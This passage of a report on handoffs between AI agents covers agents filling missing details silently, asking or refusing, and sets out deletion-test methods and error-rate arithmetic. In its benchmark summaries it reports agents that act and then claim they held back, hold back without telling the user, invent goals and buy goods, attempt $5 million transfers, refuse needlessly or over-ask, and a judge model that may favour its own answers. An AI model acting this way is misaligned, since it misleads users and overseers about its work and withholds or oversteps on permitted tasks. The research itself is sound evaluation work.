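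This matters for handoffs because half-finished work is full of such cues. A receiver that finds the menus chosen and the order form open may just place the order. In the shop, one of the Qwen models had already selected grey curtains. It acknowledged, only in its reasoning, that nobody had stated the goal. It then concluded that the user must have required grey because it had picked grey earlier, and bought the curtains. A user or another agent may never see that reasoning, so the admission doesn't count as a flag.

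#### Taking the loss into account

Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed AgentAbstain to catch both agents that fail to stop and agents that stop too readily. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs. The other version has a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing value, conflicting evidence or a broken tool. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

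The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the 17 models acted correctly on 80.6% of the complete tasks and held back correctly on 59.1% of the altered ones. On the pairs with a missing value, which are the closest to an omission in a handoff, scores ranged from 34.2% to 69.4%.

The failures on complete tasks include both ordinary mistakes with tools and needless refusals, so agents were overcautious in at most about a fifth of those tasks. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the altered tasks (79.0%) than on the complete ones (76.5%).

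Agents didn't seem to become more careful when their actions had consequences. About half of the tasks required a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, while the others only required a report. On the altered versions, agents refused or asked in 63.0% of the tasks that required a change and 62.0% of the others. This is only a rough test, because a change can be trivial and a wrong report can do serious harm. But some mistakes were hard to excuse, such as when three models tried to transfer $5 million instead of stopping. The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

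What the agents told the user matters for handoffs as well. Across the altered tasks:

- In 59.9% of runs, the agent held back and said so.
- In 19.7%, it neither held back nor objected.
- In 17.8%, it held back without telling the user that it had.
- In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have held back.

Agents rarely act and then claim they didn't, but this is particularly dangerous in a chain. If the second agent placed the lunch order but reported that it was on hold, the sender might order another 40 lunches. The test ran each task once per model and checked actions and final replies. It did not record which values agents used in place of missing ones, so the 19.7% isn't a rate of silent reconstruction.

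#### Taking the cost of a question into account

*LHAW* gave agents 285 tasks, drawn from three benchmarks, that had information deleted, and a simulated user who could answer questions about what was missing. The share of attempts in which an agent asked a question ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Flash on coding tasks to 97% for GPT-5.2 on tasks with online tools.

GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to. On the online-tool tasks, it asked the user questions in 97% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% and asked fewer questions each time. Access to the user still raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts by 32 points for both models, from 42% to 74% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A fifth of these tasks had gaps that agents could reliably fill by themselves. At that rate of asking, GPT-5.2 must have asked in at least four-fifths of its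 attempts at those tasks.

A judge model found needless questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any. For Gemini 3 Flash, it found too few questions in 31% of such attempts. This probably understates the problem, because it excludes attempts in which Gemini asked nothing. Asking often can still be worthwhile. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%.

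The researchers also varied how burdensome a question seemed by describing the user differently to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table covers 300 attempts under each description, and the score is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent reached.

| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain in score from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
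| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent responded sensibly to the descriptions, and it asked less about gaps it could fill reliably than about gaps that made the task impossible. It asked 62 more questions and scored 6.6 points higher with no description than with the very busy user, but the next 80 questions added only 2.3 points. Developers should therefore tell a receiver how disruptive a question would be and whether anybody is available to answer. An instruction to avoid interruptions also lowers performance, in this test by about 7 points.

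### Choosing the question

The cost rule helps a receiver decide whether to ask, but not what to ask. "Is there anything else I should know?" takes as much of the sender's time as "Do any of the guests have allergies?" and is less likely to get a useful reply.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to choose questions by how much the answers reveal. After each step by the main agent, this second model could put a question to a simulated user or decide that none was needed. During training, a question q with answer a earned the reward

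R = (1/n) · [log P(g | x, q, a) − log P(g | x)]

Here g is the user's true goal, written out as n tokens, x is the record of the work so far, and P is the probability that the model assigns to the goal. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal seem more likely to the model and negative if it is a distraction. Not asking earns zero, so the model learns not to ask when it expects a question to add nothing. The average reward reached about 0.15 early in training, so an answer made each token of the goal about 16% more likely on average.

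The simulated user gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise, the model could have earned rewards by asking vague questions that a helpful user would answer anyway.

Deng and colleagues tested the method with five agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. It raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. This took 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps, because early answers saved some work later. A larger model without the training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell to 23.0%. When the researchers varied the number of questions allowed, success rose up to a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because irrelevant answers distracted the agent.

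The gain is small, but there may have been little room for a larger one. The weakest Qwen agent solved 15.4% of tasks with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and only 18.0% when it had the user's full instructions from the start. There were also only 50 airline tasks, so a couple of successes can shift a result by several points, although all five agents improved.

The training method requires someone to know the true goal, so a developer could use it on past handoffs where the original request survives, but not on live ones. The reward also ignores the burden of asking a question and the harm from a wrong guess. For example, asking about the customer's favourite cuisine might reveal a lot about the order but prevent little harm. A receiver would do best to choose its question based on how much harm the answer could prevent, then use the cost rule to decide whether to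 ask it.

If several items are missing, the receiver can reduce interruptions by putting its questions in one message. It should number them, since combining several questions into one was the most common fault the judge found in *LHAW*.

### Tolerant and strict receivers

Designers of network software have argued for decades about what a program should do with a faulty message. Jon Postel, who edited many early internet standards, advised in 1980 that programs should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This became known as Postel's principle, or the robustness principle.

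A receiver has the strongest reason to tolerate imperfect messages when independent parties run the programs at each end. The receiver can't repair the sender, and the user who loses a message over a small formatting error did nothing wrong. If every program rejected every imperfect message, a network built by many different groups might never have worked. A strict program can also lose users to a tolerant rival, as a web browser would if it refused to show pages with mistakes in their code.

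RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, which Martin Thomson and David Schinazi wrote for the Internet Architecture Board in 2023, argues that tolerating faults does harm over time. When receivers quietly correct a fault, the sender's developer doesn't find out. Other programs come to depend on the faulty behaviour, and anyone who writes a new receiver has to imitate the corrections as well as follow the standard. Thomson and Schinazi point out that Postel's principle assumes that nobody can change the other programs on the network. Where people actively maintain a standard, they can fix the senders, and visible errors give them a reason to.

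The two positions disagree less about missing information than their slogans make it seem. The early specification of the Internet Protocol illustrated tolerance with technical errors whose meaning is still clear. A receiver can therefore accept a delivery time written as "11.30" instead of "11:30". If the time is missing, the receiver has no meaning to recover, and even a tolerant reading of Postel's principle gives little support to an agent that invents a time.

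The argument in RFC 9413 applies strongly when one developer controls both agents. If the receiver always fills in noon, the sender will keep omitting the time, and the developer will learn of the problem only when a customer complains. Each correction should therefore reach both the customer and whoever maintains the sender. When the sender belongs to another company, the receiver has to cope with more faults, but it can still flag what it assumed.

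Strictness can backfire too, since it can push a sender to guess. One way around this is to agree on repairs in advance. The current HTML standard specifies how a browser must interpret many kinds of faulty page, so different browsers make the same repair. Two agents could likewise agree that an order without a delivery time means noon, and that the receiver will mention this in its report. The sender could then rely on that default. A default would be unwise for allergies, where assuming the most common answer would be harmless for most guests but dangerous for a few.

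Conventional network software can make only the repairs that somebody wrote into it, while a language model can produce a plausible value for almost anything. Tolerating flawed messages is therefore riskier with an AI receiver, whose repairs a developer can't fully list in advance. A reasonable starting point is to let the receiver correct the form of a message freely, but require it to look up, ask about or flag any missing content that matters.

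## Testing a handoff and tracing its failures

A developer can tell a receiver to flag every guess, but the finished orders won't show whether it does. A deletion test, which removes a known item from the message, can check this.

### Running a deletion test

The tester needs a set of orders with known correct values. For the delivery time, the test has six steps:

1. Run each order with the complete message and check that the receiver gets it right.
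2. Remove the delivery time and run the same orders again.
3. Remove the time but mark the gap by writing "delivery time: unknown".
4. In all three versions, include some orders whose true delivery time is unusual, such as 10:15.
5. Label each run with one of the six responses: looked up, asked, left blank and said so, flagged, dropped without mention, or filled silently.
6. Compare every filled value with the true one.

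The tester then moves on to the next item. Removing two items at once makes it hard to tell which one caused a bad order.

The complete message provides a baseline. If the receiver orders for noon even when the message says 11:30, omitting the time can't explain the same mistake in a later test. The baseline also shows whether the "complete" message is in fact complete, which is easy to get wrong. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, checked this for a benchmark in which AI models build agents for businesses. A judge model decided whether the correct answer to each case followed from the written policy. The researchers then deleted the rules that the answer seemed to need and, as a control, deleted the same number of random rules. If the answer still follows from the policy after the random deletions but not after the targeted ones, the targeted rules are required items.

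With every rule in place, the correct answer followed from the policy in 59 of 60 invoice cases but only 28 of 50 contract-review cases. Some of the other 22 may be due to mistakes by the judge or wrong answers in the benchmark. But anyone who builds a deletion test on such cases could blame the receiver for gaps that were in the policy from the start.

Comparing the second and third steps shows what to repair. If the receiver often fills in the time silently when it is absent but rarely when the message says "unknown", it can handle the gap once it notices it, and better messages will help. If it fills in the time silently just as often in both steps, it is probably guessing knowingly, and the developer should change its instructions, the order form or the model. The comparison is most useful for gaps the receiver can't notice. With the nut-free meals removed, for example, nearly every run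 will probably produce 40 standard lunches, so the second step alone shows little about how the receiver would treat a gap it could see.

The tester also has to decide what the receiver can reach. If it can open the customer's request, the test shows whether it looks there. If it can't, the test shows whether it asks, flags the gap or guesses. A person or a program playing the sender has to answer the receiver's questions. Otherwise, any run in which it asks one will end there, as happened in the AM-Bench experiment. The test should use a copy of the order form that rejects blanks in the same fields as the real one, since a compulsory field may cause some of the guessing.

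Unusual values matter because a receiver that always guesses noon will look perfect if every test order is for noon. They also make the log easier to interpret. A receiver that correctly enters 11:37 almost certainly found the time somewhere, whereas a correct "12:00" could be a lucky guess.

### What 200 runs can show

Suppose a tester removes the delivery time from the messages for 200 different orders and gets these invented results:

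| Response | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up | 15 | 7.5% |
| Asked | 25 | 12.5% |
| Left blank and said so | 10 | 5% |
| Flagged an assumption | 35 | 17.5% |
| Dropped without mention | 5 | 2.5% |
| Filled silently | 110 | 55% |

The silent-filling rate is 55%. With a share p and n runs, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives about 48% to 62%. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many runs.

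Of the 110 silent fills, 22 (20%) had the wrong time. The interval for that error rate is about 13% to 27%, because it is based on only 110 runs. These silent errors occurred in 11% of all runs. The receiver guessed in 145 runs and disclosed the guess in 35 of them, or 24%. A developer who can't stop the guessing might still be able to get the receiver to disclose it more often.

#### The mix of test orders

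The 20% error rate may reflect the tester's choices more than the receiver's ability. If the receiver always guesses noon, its error rate is the share of orders with a different delivery time. A tester who gave a fifth of the orders a different time would measure an error rate of about 20%.

If only one real order in 20 has an unusual time, the same receiver will be wrong in about 5% of its silent fills, and silent errors will affect about 2.75% of real orders with a missing time rather than 11%. It is better to calculate the error rate separately for usual and unusual values, then weight each rate by how often that kind of value occurs in real orders. The result can serve as *p*, the chance of a wrong guess, in the cost rule for deciding whether to ask.

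#### No silent fills at all

A receiver that sometimes fills silently can still pass a test of 200 independent runs. If its true rate of silent fills is r, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)²⁰⁰. At r = 1.5%, that chance is about 5%, so 200 runs with no silent fills give a 95% upper limit of about 1.5% on the true rate. The usual shortcut for this limit is to divide three by the number of runs. At a rate of 1.5%, 10,000 messages without a delivery time would lead to about 150 silent fills. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no silent fills.

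This calculation counts every run as new evidence. If the tester runs each of 20 orders ten times, the repeats may mostly show the same behaviour again. In the extreme case where a receiver always treats the same order the same way, 200 clean runs provide only as much evidence as 20, and the upper limit rises to about 14%.

Mohammadi's pilot ran each case five times and found a 71% rate of unsupported claims for Claude Haiku, based on 196 uncovered parts. The formula above would give an interval of 65% to 78%. Mohammadi's interval keeps the repeats of each case together and runs from 55% to 86%, which is about as precise as 33 independent observations would give. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore write more orders before adding more repeats.

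It also helps to spread the runs over several days. In earlier runs, Mohammadi had set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness in word choice, to zero. Even so, the models gave the same verdicts on one case in nine of ten runs on one day, then the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

### Labelling the runs

A run can contain several responses. The receiver might ask for the time, get no reply, guess noon and mention the guess in its report. Without a rule for such cases, two people may label the same run differently. Song and colleagues wrote a rule for each behaviour they labelled, specifying which evidence counts and, where needed, which response takes precedence.

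For a deletion test, it seems simplest to start from the finished order:

- If the order has no delivery time, check whether the receiver was waiting for an answer to a question. If so, it asked. If not, it either left the time blank and said so, or dropped it without mention.
- If the order has a time, look in the log for its source. If a document or record stated it, the receiver looked it up. If the sender supplied it in a reply, the receiver asked.
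- If the time has no source, read what the receiver told the next reader. If it disclosed the guess, the value is a flagged assumption. Otherwise, the receiver filled it silently.

Under these rules, the run with the unanswered question counts as flagged. A receiver that finds last month's order and copies its delivery time is harder to classify. It looked something up, but the record doesn't contain this week's time, so the value is a guess and counts as flagged or silent.

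The labeller needs the log to find where the value came from, but the log can make it harder to judge disclosure. Someone who has just read the receiver's reasoning may count a phrase as disclosure even though it means nothing to the customer. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, avoided this by showing their five annotators only what the requester had seen. By their measure, 54% of 480 agent replies to a simulated requester failed, mostly because they mentioned files the requester had never seen or used labels the agent had invented. A receiver that reports "delivery set per F1 default" has mentioned its assumption, but not in a way the customer can use. The tester should probably count that run as silent.

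#### Letting a model do the labelling

Reading hundreds of runs takes time, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Jiang and colleagues built one that lists the questions a requester would need answered, then looks for each answer and must quote the passage containing it. Its verdicts matched the human majority 82% of the time, but a majority of annotators still failed 26% of the replies in which it found nothing unexplained. The same method could check for disclosure by having the judge answer "Did the customer choose this delivery time?" with a supporting quotation.

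In three rounds of 30 parts each, Mohammadi compared a model's verdicts with his own labels, which he had assigned without seeing the verdicts. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

In the first round, he and the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed on 28 of 30 parts, for a kappa of 0.89. In both disagreements, the answer used the reference text correctly but added an unsupported claim, so he created a separate verdict for such answers. In the second round, agreement fell to 18 parts, with a kappa of 0.45. Of the 12 disagreements, five were his errors, three were clear misses by the judge and four were borderline. He then wrote rules for the borderline cases. In the third round, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched his verdicts on 20 parts, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched them on 22.

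He and the judges could easily tell whether a model had answered at all, but found it much harder to tell whether an answer made a slightly stronger claim than the source. In a deletion test, the tester can expect similar trouble with half-disclosures such as "delivery around midday as usual". High agreement on the easy labels doesn't imply high agreement on the hard ones, so it makes sense to check agreement on the silent and flagged labels separately, and again after every change to the rules.

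The choice of judge can change which receiver looks better. When Claude Haiku was the judge, it scored itself as handling 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 44%, a lead of 10 percentage points with an interval of 1 to 19. When Claude Sonnet judged the same answers, Haiku scored 30% and Llama 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Haiku may have been lenient towards all answers or especially towards its own, and Mohammadi's data don't show which. He didn't try a judge from a different company, which would be a sensible addition.

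A judge's consistency is also weak evidence that its labels are correct, because it can repeat the same mistake every time. When Song and colleagues had three models label the same runs repeatedly, each model agreed well with its own earlier labels (0.85 on another chance-corrected scale) but less well with the other two models (0.72).

Ready-made "faithfulness" scores are a poor way to test a handoff because they can penalize a receiver for correctly reporting a gap. Mohammadi tried RAGAS, a common tool that measures how much of an answer the source text supports. It gave less than full marks to all 20 answers he tested, including five he considered clean, because it treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

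#### Correcting for labelling errors

A tester who has checked some labels by hand can correct the measured rate. Let s be the share of silent fills that the judge recognises, and f the share of other runs that it wrongly calls silent. Then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

With s = 90% and f = 10%, a measured rate of 55% corresponds to a true rate of about 56%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But a measured rate of 12% corresponds to a true rate of only 2.5%, so for a careful receiver, most of the apparent silent fills would be labelling errors. At 12%, a test of 200 runs has 24 apparent silent fills, few enough to read by hand.

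### Faults in messages between agents

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest related experiment, in which a program deliberately damaged messages between AI agents. The program could delay, drop, alter or shorten a message after the sender had written it. The 100 tasks covered online shopping, shop administration, forum questions, software repair and office work. A planning agent passed each task to a worker, which gathered evidence for a verifier to check, and a final agent made the decision. The researchers ran every task three times with each of three models and three arrangements of agents, both with and without faults. In the main experiment, 15,882 runs received a fault, and 80.2% of those runs failed.

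In one fault, which closely resembles a deletion, the program removed required evidence from the worker's message but left the rest intact, so the message still looked valid. The researchers called a failure silent if the agents neither rejected the message nor stopped, and the task then failed. Silent failures made up 20.7% of the 8,335 failures with complete records, but the share varied greatly between faults.

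| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrives with required parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrives with altered content | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives instead of the current one | 10.0% |
| The request to the worker never arrives | 2.3% |
| The evidence never arrives or misses its deadline | 0% |

Software can easily detect that a message hasn't arrived, but it is much harder to detect that one has arrived without something important. Such incomplete messages accounted for 69.6% of all the silent failures.

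These figures don't measure silent reconstruction, because Zhou and colleagues recorded that agents accepted incomplete evidence but not what, if anything, the agents assumed in its place. The percentages are also shares of failures. Among all faulted runs with complete records, 15.6% failed silently. About a third of the failures had no complete record, and the share of those that were silent could be different.

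Some runs counted as failures even though their final answers were correct. In one forum task, the worker's message reached the verifier without three required fields. The verifier accepted it, and the final answer matched the expected one. The run still failed because the task also required the expected evidence to support the answer. This standard is reasonable for an audit, but a reader who takes "failure" to mean a wrong answer will overestimate the harm.

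#### A second path for the evidence

In two of the arrangements, the evidence had only one route to the final decision. In the third, the worker's original evidence also went directly to the agent making the decision, bypassing the fault. In that arrangement, 53.0% of faulted runs succeeded, compared with 3.3% and 3.2% in the other two.

The second path helped only when it carried what the damaged message had lost. It raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the evidence message disappeared, but by less than one point when the fault happened before the evidence reached the split between the two paths. On a matched set of runs, adding the second path rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failures, depending on the comparison, while switching between the three models rescued at most 4.5%.

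However, the second path hardly reduced silent failures. They occurred in 17.6% of matched runs when agents worked in sequence and in 16.6% with the second path. Most of the failures it prevented were ones that somebody would have noticed. About half of the remaining failures were silent.

Checking the content was more effective against missing evidence. In a smaller study, Zhou and colleagues had the system compare the evidence with what the task required and fetch it again if something was missing. Success rose from 55.6% to 100% on one group of tasks and from 44.4% to 77.8% on forum tasks, where 77.8% was also the success rate without any fault. The check worked only if the system could still get sound evidence. When the researchers also corrupted the replacement evidence in the single-path arrangement, none of 18 runs recovered.

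For the lunch order, a second path would send the customer's original request directly to the agent that approves the order. A second copy of the sender's message wouldn't help, because it would omit the same items. The approving agent should also have a list to check against. The study suggests that without one, it may accept an order that specifies no diet, even when it has access to the request mentioning nuts.

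A tester should check the intermediate steps as well as the outcome. In one set of runs with the second path, every task succeeded, but an agent accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of the runs.

### Finding where an item went missing

After a real failure, somebody has to work out how the gap arose, whereas in a deletion test the tester created it. The repair depends on the cause. If the sender never asked about allergies, it needs a better list of questions. If it asked but left out the answer, the message format needs work. If the message mentioned the allergies and the receiver ignored them, the fault is in the receiver.

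Srivastava and colleagues applied this three-way split to logs from their benchmark, in which a main agent interviews a simulated business user and then has a sub-agent write the code. The sub-agent sees only the main agent's messages to it and files saved in a shared workspace. The finished program has to read and return data under exact field names, such as "file_data" for uploaded documents. Field names are good tracers because a simple search shows whether they appear in a message or in the code, whereas most other kinds of lost context are hard to measure.

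The audit covered 292 builds by seven models and found 54 failures involving these names:

| Cause | What the log shows | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off loss | The main agent had the name, but none of its messages to the sub-agent contained it | 29 |
| Elicitation gap | The main agent never obtained the name | 19 |
| Implementation error | The sub-agent received the name and still got it wrong | 6 |

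The 29 handoff losses were 9.9% of all builds. The real share is probably higher, because when the main agent passed on a name too late, the audit counted that as an implementation error. All 29 losses involved uploaded documents. Only three of the seven tasks used such documents, and the rate on those tasks was 23%. One contract-review task accounted for 24 of the losses. Its instructions had no section on the format of the data, which may explain why the main agent left the name out so often.

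Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name in 18 builds each on the tasks with documents, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in four, and GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight. In the coding tools made by the models' own developers, the agent that wrote the code could read the data format from a file, and the three models tested there never failed to read an uploaded document. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their sub-agent such a file too, so that the main agent would no longer need to copy the name correctly.

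A better message format would not fix the 19 elicitation gaps. Claude Opus 5 obtained 65% of the requirements that the business user held back, the most of any model, while human participants obtained 83%. When the researchers put all the requirements in writing instead, scores for two Claude models rose by 6.8 to 19.8 points in all four comparisons, though the researchers didn't test whether chance could explain the differences. A developer who looks only at the messages may therefore miss a large part of the problem.

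#### Messages that are accurate but don't help

An audit has to compare the message with what the receiver needed, because a truthful message can still leave out the essential fact. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, one agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a machine requires, and another knows which type has arrived. If each reports only the probability that the types match, both will correctly say 50% whatever they have observed, and neither message will contain the answer they could have found by combining their observations.

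A receiver's question can also reveal where an omission happened. In an example from *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a main agent had collected crime rates for several postal codes and asked a sub-agent to check the rest, but didn't pass on the earlier figures. The sub-agent finished its searches, reported that it couldn't confirm which area had the lowest rate, and requested the missing numbers. The system supplied them, then recorded the omission as a fault in the original instruction and used it as training feedback for the main agent. The task ended well, so a developer who studied only failed runs would have missed the problem. Every question a receiver asks is worth logging, along with the information that would have made it unnecessary.

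#### General classifications of failure

Developers can also read such logs using MAST, an earlier and broader classification of failures in multi-agent systems that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, they attribute a large share of failures to information that agents lose or misread between them. The MAST category "information withholding" describes what the sender did, so a developer looking for silent reconstruction would still have to label the receiver's response.

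Language models are not good at applying these categories. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the labelled MAST failures various models could find in a log. GPT-OSS-120B found 9.5%, and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B found 31.5%. Hou and colleagues then told the models which kinds of error tend to follow which others, and had them look again for likely consequences. GPT-OSS-120B's share rose to 18.7%, and Mistral's to 34.6%. Newer models may do better, but an automatic search for every kind of failure is still a weak way to look for silent guesses. It is much easier to check whether one known value, such as 11:37, passed from the request to the message and then to the order.

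### Counting guesses between two agents

No published study appears to have counted how often one AI agent fills a gap in another agent's message without saying so. The closest studies each leave out part of what such a count would need.

In one build from the AppSci-Bench audit, Claude Opus 4.8, as the main agent, told its sub-agent that the program might receive files but didn't name the field that held their contents. The sub-agent's guesses are visible in its code, which tried "content", then "data", then "b64". None of these was right, so the finished program never read the contracts it was supposed to review. It scored 0.37, while a similar build whose instructions mentioned the file data scored 0.50.

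This is direct evidence of a receiver inventing values for an omitted item. But the audit measures lost information rather than silent reconstruction, because Srivastava and colleagues don't count such guesses across the 29 builds or report whether this sub-agent told the main agent that it had guessed.

*Lost in Delegation* (2026) counts made-up details, but those added by the sender rather than the receiver. In its experiments, a main agent rewrites a request about a book or other work as a query for a second agent, which does the search. The main agents often added details that weren't in the request. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it specified the medium of the work in up to 98% of queries about works from before its training data ended. For newer books, only 4% to 6% of the media it added were correct. It added authors' names much less often for newer books, which suggests some caution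 about unfamiliar ones, but that caution didn't extend to other details.

A wrong detail can make the second agent look for a different work from the one the user wanted. The study also describes a case in which the second agent guessed "1913" and the main agent adopted that guess as its final answer.

Zhou and colleagues could count silent reconstructions directly by adding two labels to their experiment, which already removes known fields from messages and records what each agent received and did. One label would give the value that the next agent used in place of the missing one, and the other would show whether the agent disclosed the guess. Other researchers can't label the existing runs because the published data leave out the raw logs, but they could rerun the experiment with the public code.

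## Estimating the effect on a chain of agents

A deletion test covers one handoff, but a lunch order may go through several. One agent reads the customer's request, and four others in turn choose a caterer, place the order, book a room and write to the guests. A developer can roughly estimate how often a silent error enters such a chain by multiplying a few rates.

### The basic calculation

For one required item at one handoff,

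chance of a silent error = o × s × w

- *o* is the chance that the sender omits the item.
- *s* is the share of omissions that the receiver fills silently.
- *w* is the share of silent fills that are wrong.

The invented deletion test in the previous section gave s = 0.55 and w = 0.20. A developer would measure o by comparing real messages with a list of required items. If o is 0.10, the chance of a silent error is 1.1%. That value of o is close to the 9.9% of builds in which the AppSci-Bench audit found a handoff loss, though the audit covered only one kind of item.

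Five required items and four handoffs give 20 chances for a silent error. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − osw)²⁰ = 1 − 0.989²⁰ ≈ 20%

The table shows how this changes with the length of the chain and with the share of gaps that receivers fill silently.

| Handoffs | s = 0.55 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | 42% | 5% |

These figures are less precise than they look. The 200-run test put s between 48% and 62%, and w between 13% and 27%. Using both low values or both high values gives a range of 12% to 29% for four handoffs, before allowing for uncertainty about o. The tester also chose which items to remove, whereas real senders may tend to leave out whatever seems too ordinary to mention. In that case, the true w would be lower than the test's estimate.

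Senders still leave an average of two omissions per run when s is cut to 0.05. At s = 0.55, receivers fill 1.1 of them silently and respond to the other 0.9 in some other way, such as asking or flagging. At s = 0.05, they respond to 1.9 in some other way, so somebody has about one more question, flag or search to deal with per run. If receivers respond by silently dropping part of the work, the lower s is no improvement.

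### Ordinary and unusual cases

An average error rate can hide where the errors fall. Suppose a receiver's guesses are wrong in 2.5% of ordinary cases and 90% of unusual ones, and a fifth of cases are unusual. Then

w = (0.8 × 0.025) + (0.2 × 0.90) = 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20

Nine out of ten wrong guesses fall on the unusual cases, where the omitted item mattered most. If a message omits the time a customer wants lunch, the receiver will choose noon. This does little harm if the customer wanted noon, but a customer who wanted 11:30 needed the message to include the time, because nobody would guess it.

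In one case from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate computers, the receiver chose the ordinary value even though the details suggested an exception. GPT-4.1 had to share a user's notes. The request didn't specify an access level but indicated that the user hardly knew the person getting the notes. The agent kept the default, "Full Access". *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists this as a general type of failure, in which agents apply common expectations as if they always held. Its examples for web tasks include inventing an email address and assuming that a policy allows an action.

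Averages can also mislead a developer who uses the cost rule to decide when a receiver should ask. Suppose a wrong guess costs $10 in an ordinary case and $500 in an unusual one. The average cost of a wrong guess is $108, and multiplying it by the average error rate of 20% gives an expected loss of $21.60 per silent fill. Calculating the two groups separately gives $90.20, because the receiver guesses wrong more often in the unusual cases, where errors cost more.

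Estimating w separately for different items and cases would help. *LHAW* does something similar when preparing its tests, scoring each piece of information for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. Items that are critical and seem easy to guess deserve the most attention. Improving the receiver's guesses in ordinary cases achieves much less, since getting all of them right would lower the average error rate only from 20% to 18%.

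Completion rates also hide the problem. In tests by Huang and colleagues, agents finished about as many runs as usual but broke the rules missing from their instructions.

### Errors that share a cause

The 20% estimate assumes that errors are independent across items and handoffs. In a real chain, the same model may write all the messages, and every item comes from the same customer, so errors may share causes. If one cause determined the result for all 20 chances, only 1.1% of runs would contain a silent error, but each of those would contain 20. If each of the five items instead had its own result, repeated at every handoff, 5% of runs would contain errors, with at least four in each. The average is 0.22 errors per run in all three cases, so when errors share causes, fewer runs contain errors, but those runs contain more of them.

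*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the formula for independent errors gives an upper limit when errors tend to occur together. In the lunch example, suppose the items in each order are either all ordinary or all unusual, with the error rates given above. The chance of at least one silent error over four handoffs is about 3% for an ordinary order and 64% for an unusual one. Across all orders it is 15%, rather than the 20% the formula gives. A developer who sees only the 15% would not know that nearly two-thirds of unusual orders go wrong.

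*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the independence assumption. It gave 19 models access to simulated online services and set them chains of up to 20 dependent tasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models completed 74.4% of the 20-task runs, compared with the 41.4% predicted by multiplying the pass rates on the separate tasks. Both figures exclude two of the eleven simulated services, which contained nearly all the chains that no model could complete.

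Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a chain's score depended on the final task and only some of the earlier ones. Wan and colleagues think the rest reflects real ability, since a model that does well on a service's early tasks tends to do well on its later ones. Failures also clustered by service. Of the 169 runs in which the agent left the service in the correct state but returned a wrong or incomplete answer, 167 came from two services. A single agent worked through each chain, so the result casts doubt on multiplying error rates in general but provides no evidence about handoffs.

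*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) studied several agents working together and found that 67% of failed runs went wrong at two or more of four stages. This fits the idea that errors cluster, but frequent failures would also sometimes coincide by chance.

The multiplied estimate can also be too low. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out sales tax, warns that handoffs can introduce failures of their own. Rates measured on agents working alone would not include these failures, so a developer should measure the rates on the actual handoffs.

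Checks also catch fewer errors when agents make mistakes for the same reasons. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues of three agents that sorted cases together. Joint errors were 3.5 times as common as they would have been if the agents had erred independently, and 57% of all errors occurred when the agents agreed. If the agent that approves the lunch order also expects lunch at noon, it is unlikely to question a guessed delivery time of noon.

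### What happens to a wrong value later

Later agents may correct a silent error before it does any harm. If *r* is the chance that they do, the chance that an error reaches the end is

o × s × w × (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the 20% in the example falls to about 10%.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how often wrong values survive in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. They planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's text. Without any checks, 60.7% of the wrong figures survived in the final report. When a program compared the figures with the correct ones after every handoff, 16.2% survived. In the lunch example, survival rates like these would reduce the 20% to about 13% and 3.5%. The program was given the correct figures, but a working chain would need access to the source record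 to make the same comparison.

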